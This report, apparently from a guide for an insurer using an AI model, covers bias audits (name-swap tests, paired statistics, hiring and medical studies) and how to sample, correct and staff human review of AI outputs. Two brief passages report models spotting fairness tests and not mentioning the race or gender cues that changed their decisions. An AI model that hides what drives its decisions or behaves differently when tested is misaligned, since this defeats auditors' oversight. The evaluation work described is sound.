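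The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law, between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit, published in December 2025, called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the department had found one.

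These were potential violations, and 32 companies are too few to estimate how many employers in the city break the law. But the difference between 17 and one is hard to explain by chance, since both sets of reviewers looked at the same companies. The department had particular trouble when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit. A candidate who doesn't know that software screened an application has no reason to complain about it, so a system that relies on complaints will miss the employers who disclose least.

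The audit made 13 recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) says the department has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division under Commissioner Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Algorithmic decision-making is among Levine's early priorities, and the law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

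## Can swapping names or other details reveal bias?

A counterfactual test changes only the details in an input that signal a protected attribute, then compares the outputs. The insurer can send its assistant the same letter about a damaged roof twice, once signed Greg Baker and once signed Jamal Washington, and see whether the recommendation changes. The insurer doesn't need to know any real customer's ethnicity, because it supplies both names.

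Economists first used this method on employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a 2004 experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with typically White names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

### How to run the test as a routine

The insurer starts with a sample of stored letters, or with templates that have blanks for the details it wants to vary. Stored letters are more realistic but take more preparation. A program has to replace the name wherever it appears, including in email addresses, and change titles and pronouns to match. Staff should leave out letters that reveal the original customer in other ways, such as by mentioning a church.

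A name-swapping test needs several names for each group. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked models to rate patients' pain from 0 to 10 in cases that differed only in the patient's identity. They used two names for White men, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. Gemma 3 12B rated the other groups' pain 0.133 points higher on average than Greg Baker's, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If they had used only Greg Baker, the model's response to that one name would have looked like a slight bias against White men.

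The letter must also leave the model something to decide. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in each case, and two of the four models repeated that number every time. If a claim file already contains an assessor's recommendation, a model could likewise copy it, and the test could miss bias.

The insurer then runs every version several times with the same model, instructions and settings, and stores both the decision and the text. It can repeat the search on each run to test the whole service, including whether a name changes which passages the search fetches, or supply the same passages each time to test the model alone.

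### Separating the swap from chance

Suppose the roof claim is borderline, and the assistant recommends paying it in 60% of runs under either name. Two runs will then give different recommendations 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, so one refusal for Jamal Washington and one payment for Greg Baker are very weak evidence of bias.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues measured this background disagreement in a clinical assistant (*Instability Floors*, 2026). They ran each of sixteen invented cases ten times without changing a word, and the assistant's decisions differed in 8.7% of the pairs of runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, so an insurer has to measure the rate on its own system.

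Many audits report a flip rate, the share of paired inputs for which the decision changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no decision on one case,

expected flip rate = average disagreement between identical runs + (effect of the swap)²

If Jamal Washington's name lowers the chance of payment from 60% to 50%, identical runs disagree 50% of the time under his name and 48% under the other, an average of 49%. The name's effect adds 0.1², or one percentage point, making the flip rate 50%. The insurer would easily overlook such a small increase, even though a 10-point disadvantage is serious.

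Counting the direction of each disagreement works much better. The insurer can pair the first run under one name with the first under the other, and so on. The table shows the expected results for this letter.

| Recommendation | 100 pairs of runs | 400 pairs of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pay both | 30 | 120 |
| Pay only Greg Baker | 30 | 120 |
| Pay only Jamal Washington | 20 | 80 |
| Pay neither | 20 | 80 |
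| McNemar statistic | 1.6 | 7.6 |

McNemar's test ignores the pairs that agree. If b pairs favour one name and c favour the other, the statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The gap is 10 points in both columns, but 100 pairs are too few to distinguish it from chance.

An insurer usually cares more about the average effect over many letters, and one run of each version per letter is enough to test that. Suppose it tests 1,000 letters and the recommendations differ on 60, of which 40 favour Greg Baker and 20 favour Jamal Washington. The gap is 2 percentage points and the statistic is 6.0. If the 60 had split 32 to 28, the flip rate would still be 6%, but the statistic would be 0.15.

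Pairing also needs much less data. Detecting that 2-point gap with 80% power takes about 1,200 letters, whereas distinguishing live payment rates of 50% and 48% would take about 9,800 claims from each group. The live comparison needs more because the claims themselves differ, while each letter in the paired test is its own control.

An average can still hide effects that cancel out. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found that changing the name on a summarised résumé could change the candidate's score without consistently favouring any group. To find letters where the name matters, the insurer has to run individual letters many times, starting with borderline claims.

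### What the hiring studies found

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models that screened job candidates under instructions not to discriminate. The models showed almost no bias with simple prompts. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the employer's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, Mistral Small's gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps reached about 12 points when averaged over four versions of the instruction, and 15 points for some combinations of model, context and instruction.

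All of these gaps favoured Black candidates, and the gender gaps favoured women. Meta's description praised diversity, which might have explained the direction of the gaps, but removing those phrases made little difference. Asking the models to reason before they answered eliminated the racial gap, but it returned when the researchers added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

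Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender. Neither ever appeared in the model's written reasoning, so an auditor who reads only the logged reasoning would miss this bias.

Gao and colleagues looked for changes over time by giving fourteen models the same 24,024 pairs of applications. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured the White name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.1 points (McNemar statistic about 186). Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender. The evidence for a reversal is strong within this test, but only one model represents the earlier period.

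Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for the number of tests, including a hiring advantage for Black names of 0.047 points on a five-point scale. When the models ranked four candidates, the advantage of being listed first was at least as large as any racial difference measured.

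On this evidence, the old preference for White names has disappeared, and the preference for Black names is now small or undetectable in simple tests. That preference may be larger in practice, because neither study used the long company descriptions that brought out the bias in 2025. Gao and colleagues gave the models only basic facts about each job, and Vohra and Ravikiran kept their prompts minimal. An insurer should test with its full production prompt, and again whenever that prompt or the model changes.

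### What the medical studies found

In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 versions of the patient's background. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the models recommended scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients, and advised no further tests more often for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that some LGBTQIA+ groups received recommendations for a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often as other groups.

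Differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that Omar's team also ran 100 cases five times each and found no significant difference between the repetitions.

In May 2026, *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* applied the same method to OpenEvidence, a tool that answers from medical literature and that tens of thousands of US doctors use daily. Its triage, test and treatment recommendations were consistent across groups, but its mental health recommendations were not. It recommended mental health screening in 9% of responses about patients with no stated identity, 22% to 24% for transgender patients, 47% for Black transgender women and 78% to 87% for homeless patients. A doctor might defend some extra screening for homeless patients, who more often have mental illnesses, but it is much harder to justify recommending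 it for Black transgender women at twice the rate for transgender patients.

Young and Matthews found no such pattern for race and sex in pain care. In November 2026 they tested 17 models in 24 configurations, and none of their 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing across the whole study. Six were significant under a weaker correction within one configuration, all in favour of Black patients. On the 50 cases written by a clinician, the data ruled out differences in pain ratings larger than about a quarter of a point. The estimates for opioid decisions were less precise, so moderate differences remain possible. The choice of model mattered far more, and the share of responses recommending the high dose for a White man ranged from 6% to 93% depending on the model.

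These results don't contradict the OpenEvidence study, which found differences in mental health screening and for other identities. Evidence on emergency triage is more mixed. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reported gaps between combinations of race and sex. An earlier audit by Young and Matthews found that swapping the patient's gender changed 9.9% to 43.8% of triage decisions, depending on the model. Those figures are hard to interpret because, according to Bellibatlu and colleagues, the audit did not report how often identical runs gave different decisions.

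### How to score letters and replies

Two customers may receive the same decision but different letters. One letter might explain how to appeal, while the other is curt and hints at fraud. A program can compare effort by counting words, and a judge model can count specific next steps or check whether each letter mentions an appeal. To compare tone, the judge model can read both letters with the names removed and choose the warmer or more suspicious one.

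Stereotypes are harder to score because random differences can look like bias. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) describes a method developed at OpenAI for scoring them. ChatGPT sometimes remembers a user's name, so the researchers took 1.1 million real opening messages and generated new replies as if the users had other names. They did not replay whole conversations, because a different first reply could have changed what the user wrote next.

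Suppose a user asks for project ideas, and the chatbot suggests engineering half the time and education half the time, regardless of the user's name. In 25% of pairs, the man will get engineering and the woman education, which looks like a stereotype. The reverse will happen in another 25%. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the second rate from the first, which gives zero here.

By this measure, fewer than 0.1% of random pairs showed a harmful gender stereotype. When users asked for a story, the rate exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but stayed below 1% for the other five models on every task. The judge found no significant difference in the quality of replies to different groups. All six models are now old, but OpenAI still included a first-person fairness evaluation in its safety report on GPT-5.6.

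The judge, GPT-4o, was itself biased. When the researchers told it which reply went to which group, it labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, often even after they swapped the groups. They reduced this problem by hiding this information and asking the judge which reply would stereotypically go to which group. They also presented every pair in both orders, because a judge may favour whichever reply comes first.

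They then compared the judge's ratings with the average ratings of a diverse group of people. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Groups compared | GPT-4o as judge | Llama 3.1 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 0.69 |

GPT-4o's score for stereotypes about Hispanic users is therefore a poor guide to what people would find harmful. The paper concludes that judges from other companies were not substantially better than GPT-4o at agreeing with people, but Llama was on this comparison. The samples were small (50 pairs of replies for gender), so the ranking of the judges is uncertain.

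Judges can also find differences that people don't notice. GPT-4o rated the reply to the woman as the simpler in language in 52.1% of pairs, a statistically significant result over 100,000 prompts. But its ratings of simplicity correlated with people's at only 0.48. Before acting on such a result, the insurer should have staff compare some of the same letters without seeing the names or the judge's scores.

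### What a swap cannot isolate

Besides ethnicity and sex, a name may suggest that a customer is old, poor or foreign, and a model may react to any of these. The insurer can choose names that people associate with similar ages and incomes, but few sets of names will match perfectly. It could instead state the customer's ethnicity in the letter, but real customers rarely do so, and an explicit label may make the model more careful. Young and Matthews cite a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different signals of membership in the same group changed responses in ways that only partly overlapped. Results that agree across several kinds of signal are therefore better evidence than results from any one kind.

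Some details should change the answer. A pregnant patient may need a different drug, a customer's nationality may affect their legal rights, and an assistant helping a wheelchair user find temporary housing after a fire should mention access. Bellibatlu and colleagues list in advance the combinations of attribute and decision for which a difference may be medically justified, and exclude them from claims of bias. Without such a list, auditors could call any difference they found justified.

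Other signals are hard to change in isolation. Young and Matthews cite research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone. To test for this, the insurer would have to rewrite a letter in another dialect, which may also change its tone, its clarity or how educated the writer seems. Details of a person's life history pose a similar problem. Karvonen and Marks removed candidates' names and added membership of an alumni group at either a historically Black college or a mostly White one. The models again favoured the candidates linked to the Black college, but a college also signals prestige and region. The gap shrank when the researchers edited the models' internal representation of race, which was their best evidence that race mattered.

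Models can also recognise that they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran asked their models to rank four applications that were identical except for names associated with different races. They then asked an open question about the purpose of the request, and the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. When the applications differed in quality, the models gave that answer only 2% of the time. The models had ranked all the applications equal when only the names differed, but they did the same when only a hobby differed, so this is not clear evidence of hidden bias. A model should be less likely to recognise the test if an insurer replays ordinary letters one at a time than if it shows the model several versions together.

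Groups can also have unequal outcomes even when the model treats paired letters equally. In the earlier example of the district with older houses, swapping names would change nothing, although minority customers have a lower payment rate. The fairness of that gap depends on whether the age of the house is a good reason to refuse those claims, which a name swap cannot test.

Supporters of the method can reply, with good reason, that only a swap isolates the model's own contribution to a gap in payment rates. Live rates also depend on other factors, such as the mix of claims. A swap holds those factors fixed, so if the average result changes by more than chance allows, the changed words must be the cause.

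The swap, however, isolates the model's reaction to those words. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) notes that a flipped decision in hiring software shows influence within the model but not causation in the real world. Replacing Greg Baker with Jamal Washington leaves the house, the policy and the wording of the letter unchanged, but in real life, discrimination may already have affected where a customer could buy a house and how well they could maintain its roof.

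## How many outputs must people review, and how many errors do they miss?

Claims handlers review the assistant's draft recommendations before release, and other staff audit a sample of past outputs to estimate how often the assistant is wrong. The audit usually comes too late to help the customers in the sample, but the insurer needs the error rate for its other calculations.

### Which outputs to read

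In a simple random sample, every output in the month's log has the same chance of selection. If 2% of the insurer's 100,000 outputs are bad, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 bad ones, from which reviewers would estimate a rate between about 1.1% and 2.9%. They would spend about 98% of their time on good outputs.

In flag-triggered review, staff read only the outputs a detector flags, which lets them find errors much faster. With the earlier detector, which has 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, about 16% of flagged outputs are bad. But reviewers never see the outputs the detector passed, so they cannot tell how many errors it misses.

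Suppose reviewers usually confirm 1,800 errors a month among the flags, but one month they confirm only 900. The assistant may have improved, so that 1% of its outputs are bad instead of 2%, in which case the detector raises about 10,800 flags. Or the assistant may be as bad as before while the detector's recall has fallen from 90% to 45%, perhaps because the provider changed the model, in which case the detector raises about 10,700 flags. Reviewers would see almost the same numbers in both cases, although the detector would miss 100 errors in the first and 1,100 in the second.

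A stratified sample avoids this blind spot. The insurer divides the outputs into 11,600 flagged and 88,400 passed, and draws 500 at random from each. If reviewers find 78 bad outputs in the first group and 1 in the second, the estimate is

0.116 × 78/500 + 0.884 × 1/500 ≈ 2.0%

Without the weights, the insurer would divide 79 by 1,000 and wrongly report 7.9%. The weighted estimate from the 1,000 reviews has a margin of error of about 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample would need about 2,800 outputs to match that precision.

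The estimate of missed errors is still rough. One bad output in 500 suggests the detector missed about 177 errors in the month, but the 95% interval is about 4 to 980, so its recall could be anywhere from 65% to nearly 100%. An insurer that wants a more precise estimate has to read more of the outputs the detector passed. It may also want to sample refused claims or answers in Spanish separately, because a simple random sample might include few of them.

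### How many outputs to read

A sample with no errors in it does not show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% for 300 outputs gives an upper 95% bound of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the sample size. This insurer could find no bad outputs in a sample of 300 and still produce almost 1,000 a month.

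The same equation gives the number of reviews needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error of a particular kind:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Reviewers need to read about 3,000 outputs to be reasonably sure of finding an error that occurs once in 1,000, assuming they recognise every error they read. If they notice only 60% of errors, they will find one in 0.06% of outputs, and the number of outputs they need to read rises to about 5,000. The hours in the table assume three minutes per output.

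| True error rate | Reviews if reviewers notice every error | Reviews if they notice 60% | Hours for the larger number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 500 | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 2,500 |

Random sampling is impractical for very rare errors, however serious. An insurer worried about an error that occurs in one in 10,000 answers, such as revealing another customer's details, would do better to write a search for that specific error.

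Estimating an error rate requires reviewing more outputs than finding a single error. To estimate a 2% error rate to within half a percentage point, a simple random sample needs about 3,000 outputs. A larger sample does not correct for errors that reviewers miss. If reviewers notice 60% of the errors, they will report a rate of about 1.2% whether they read 3,000 outputs or 30,000.

### Correcting a judge model that grades everything

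A judge model can grade all 100,000 outputs, but the share it flags mixes real errors with its own mistakes, as on Vectara's leaderboard. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for medical screening tests:

true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Suppose the judge flags 12% of outputs, and a human-labelled sample shows that it has 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. The corrected rate is

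(0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) ≈ 9.3%

As a check, 9,333 bad outputs would produce 7,467 correct flags, and the other 90,667 outputs would produce 4,533 false ones, which makes 12,000.

The insurer estimates the judge's recall and false-positive rate from the sample, so both estimates are uncertain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. In one example, the judge passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. An interval narrower than 10 percentage points then requires about 200 human labels, even with an unlimited number of judged answers.

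They also show how to divide the labels between good and bad outputs. In the insurer's example, 200 labels would give the most precise estimate with about 157 good outputs and 43 bad ones, because the false-positive rate matters most when most outputs are good. The insurer has to find the 43 bad outputs without relying on the judge's flags, since the judge would otherwise appear to have perfect recall.

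Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same two sources of data in a simpler way:

estimate = average judge score on all outputs + average of (human score − judge score) on the sample

A bad output scores 1 and a good one scores 0, and the judge's average score over all outputs is 12%. Staff then label 500 random outputs and find that the judge missed 9 bad ones and flagged 23 good ones. On average, the staff's score minus the judge's is (9 − 23)/500 = −2.8 points, so the estimated share of bad outputs is 9.2%.

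A refinement called PPI++ weights the judge's scores to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is useless, the weight falls to about zero and the estimate depends on the human labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples.

The benefit depends heavily on the judge and on how common errors are. The table shows the results of the large-sample formulas for two cases. Each figure is the number of labels a simple random sample would need to match the precision of 200 labels used as described.

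| Use of 200 human labels | 9.3% bad; judge has 80% recall, 5% false positives | 2% bad; judge has 90% recall, 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, ignoring the judge | 200 | 200 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 164 | 28 |
| PPI | 267 | 43 |
| PPI++ | 364 | 228 |
| 100 flagged and 100 passed outputs, reweighted | 435 | 556 |

In both cases, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a less precise result than using the same number of human labels without the judge. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two answers. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to help.

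The last row suggests that when errors are rare, an imperfect judge is better used to choose which outputs people review. With a 2% error rate, 200 labels would include only a few of the errors that the judge passed, so real results would be rougher than the table implies. But the advantage over the other methods is large.

### When the corrections break

PPI needs labels from the same period as the outputs, because the average difference between human and judge scores depends on how common errors are. Suppose the insurer's error rate rises from 9.3% to 20%. The judge now flags 20% of outputs. PPI with the old labels subtracts 2.7 points and gives 17.3%, which is too low. The Rogan-Gladen formula still gives the right answer, (0.20 − 0.05)/0.75 = 20%, because the judge's recall and false-positive rate have not changed. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

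But those two rates may well change when the assistant's model changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction, using one set of calibration labels for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49, so the wrong result looked statistically significant.

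The judge was very poor at grading Gemma. Its Youden's J (recall minus false-positive rate) was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, about three times too large. Fiedler advises evaluators to report J for each model and to weaken their claims when it is low or differs between models. An insurer comparing two versions of its assistant should therefore label a new random sample from each.

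PPI also requires that the outputs people label be chosen at random. If staff label only the outputs that look odd, the average difference will not represent the rest. Choosing each batch based on earlier results causes a related problem, because most of these methods assume a sampling plan fixed in advance, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

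*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends that evaluators using PPI tune the judge's prompt on different examples from the ones used to correct it, because a judge tuned to fit the labelled sample will look more accurate than it is. It also recommends labelling at least 30 outputs for each version being compared. For an insurer with a 2% error rate, 30 is far too few, because more than half of such samples would contain no bad outputs.

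Arawjo also recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between judge and human scores, and advises against using a judge below 0.2. The two judges in the table of 200 labels have squared correlations of about 0.45 and 0.12. The second has higher recall, but errors are so rare that its false alarms outnumber its correct flags.

The correction is still needed when the judge's scores agree closely with people's. Researchers often report high agreement and then run statistical tests on the judge's raw scores. In one case in Arawjo's simulations, agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but tests on yes-or-no scores found a nonexistent difference about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A small bias towards one version, such as higher scores for longer answers, is enough to cause this when the judge has graded thousands of outputs.

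All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. If reviewers miss 40% of bad outputs at random, even a perfect correction will give an estimate of 5.6% when the true rate is 9.3%.

### How many errors reviewers miss

In a 2025 simulation in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal with them adequately, so only 25% to 35% did. If reviewers caught 30% of errors, the insurer would need about 10,000 reviews instead of 3,000 to find a one-in-1,000 error.

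Four errors and 20 doctors are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and a doctor may be more careful with a real patient. But errors were unusually common in the simulation, at more than one draft in five, and experiments on visual search suggest that people miss more errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people looked for a target in images. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

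*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes misses of rare targets mainly to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. These miss rates do not apply directly to an insurer's staff, because checking a paragraph against a policy is a different task from spotting a shape. But bad outputs are similarly rare for an auditor reading what the detector passed, at about one in 440.

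This is a particular problem for the stratified sample. Errors are rarest among the outputs the detector passed, and reviewers are probably least alert there, but each error in that group matters most because one bad output in the sample represents 177. The insurer can mix flagged and passed outputs into a single queue without showing which are which, so that reviewers cannot relax on the passed ones. About 8% of the outputs in the queue will then be bad.

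People also tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when they have evidence against it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

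| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half right after a wrong suggestion. The task involved images and the product was simulated, so the result shows how people respond to supposed AI advice but is weaker evidence about any real tool.

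Training does not fully protect people from a model's errors either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice for one group. NEJM Clinician reports that this group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though using the model was optional.

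Evidence from law is less direct. The court cases in Charlotin's database show that many people did not check their citations or checked them badly, but the database does not give a miss rate because nobody knows how many fabrications lawyers caught before filing. The work of checking is also growing. *Legal Hallucination* tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on 92 drafting tasks and found that newer models cite more cases per document, including less familiar cases that take longer to verify.

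In a 2026 trial closer to last-minute review, about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota had 20 minutes to revise their own memos with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of the memos became slightly worse, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*. The trial measured the quality of the memos but not how many errors the students caught. Customer service staff work with shorter texts and have less time than doctors or lawyers, so an insurer should measure its own reviewers' miss rate instead of using one from another profession.

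### How to run a review

A written rubric defines what counts as an error. Without one, reviewers will disagree about whether to pass the true but unsupported sentence about reporting damage online. During a two-month pilot in 2024, doctors graded 356 of 7,545 clinic notes that an AI tool had drafted from recorded visits. They used a form, described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, to check for wrongly included material, omissions, hallucinations and bias, and to rate possible harm from 0 to 5. An insurer can use a harm scale to rate a wrongly refused claim as more serious than a misspelt street name.

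A review rubric needs a separate item for omissions because nothing in the text shows that something is missing. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, and the seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. The test did not involve people, but human readers face the same difficulty. The rubric item could be "Does an exclusion apply that the answer leaves out?"

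Reviewers also need the sources. According to an AI summary in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a doctor had raised a patient's diabetes medication because the condition was getting worse. A reviewer who opened the full record found that the doctor had raised it because the patient tolerated the lower dose, and that the blood test had not yet been done.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how access to sources affected an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked drafts about companies' accounts. Without looking anything up, it caught none of the planted errors. It caught 32% when it could look up one line of the accounts, 48% with three lines and 100% with nine. Each percentage is based on 25 faulty drafts. People may perform differently, but no reviewer can reliably catch a plausible wrong figure without the correct figure to compare it with.

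The time allowed per item should depend on how much the reviewer has to look up. Three minutes may be enough to compare an excess with a policy schedule, but not to check a page-long recommendation against photographs and an assessor's report. Auditing 1,000 outputs takes 50 hours at three minutes each and 167 hours at ten. Extra time alone may not help much. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies for missed targets, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together, neither of which helped. The only remedy that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, but it also produced more false alarms.

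Staff can plant errors in the review queue by altering some good outputs, then tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that people searching images missed fewer targets when the researchers added known targets and gave feedback. When people searched for two kinds of target, the benefit for each depended on how often the researchers had planted that kind. An insurer that plants only wrong excess figures will probably train its staff to find mainly those errors, so it should also plant omissions and misread exclusions.

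Planted errors also show what share of errors reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 45% to 74%. An audit that found errors in 1.2% of outputs would then imply a true rate of about 2.0%, with a range of 1.6% to 2.7% that doesn't include the audit's own sampling error. The estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. Staff also have to remove the planted outputs from the results and keep them out of any queue that leads to a customer.

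In a double review, two people grade the same output independently. If each catches 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 1 − 0.4² = 84%. But their misses are usually related, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. If each reviewer catches 90% of the easier half of the errors and 30% of the harder half, the pair catches only 75%.

Double review also halves the number of outputs that the same staff can read. With time for 5,000 readings, they would find more errors by reading 5,000 outputs once and catching 60% of the errors than by reading 2,500 twice and catching 84%. The insurer could review most of its sample once and give a second review to perhaps a fifth of it, along with every output where a mistake would be expensive.

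The second readings show how consistently staff apply the rubric. Suppose two reviewers grade 1,000 outputs. Both pass 970, both fail 10, and each fails another 10 that the other passes. They agree on 98%, which sounds excellent, but two people who failed 2% of outputs at random would agree on 96.08%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.49

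Kappa values above 0.6 are commonly called "substantial" agreement. A low kappa usually means the rubric is unclear or one reviewer is less careful. Reviewers can have a high kappa and still be wrong. For example, two reviewers who both check last year's policy will agree on an outdated excess of $250.

### Review before release

Audits can be done slowly, but a claims handler has to decide while the customer waits. The handler also sees the draft first, which produces automation bias. If 2% of the 10,000 monthly recommendations are bad and handlers catch 60% of them, 80 bad decisions reach customers each month. If handlers do only as well as the doctors in Biro's simulation, the number rises to between 130 and 150.

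Warnings on individual drafts may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. They tested a note about the model's accuracy on a benchmark, combined with a red, amber or green light on each case based on ratings from three other language models. Doctors who saw both scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). It is unclear from the trial which part worked, and a green light on a wrong draft could make a handler less careful. Asking the AI to explain itself is a weaker remedy, since explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

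Experiments with planted errors may exaggerate how often reviewers miss errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics where researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes which doctors had received a chatbot's assessment. They did little better than chance, which suggests that the doctors were not copying the assessments. But this does not show whether the doctors would have noticed an error.

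Reviewing every draft also uses up much of the time the assistant was supposed to save. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care staff that found AI drafts often lacked clinical context and could add to doctors' editing work. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human checking as an open question in monitoring. At three minutes each, reviewing the insurer's 10,000 monthly recommendations takes 500 hours, ten times as long as auditing 1,000 outputs.

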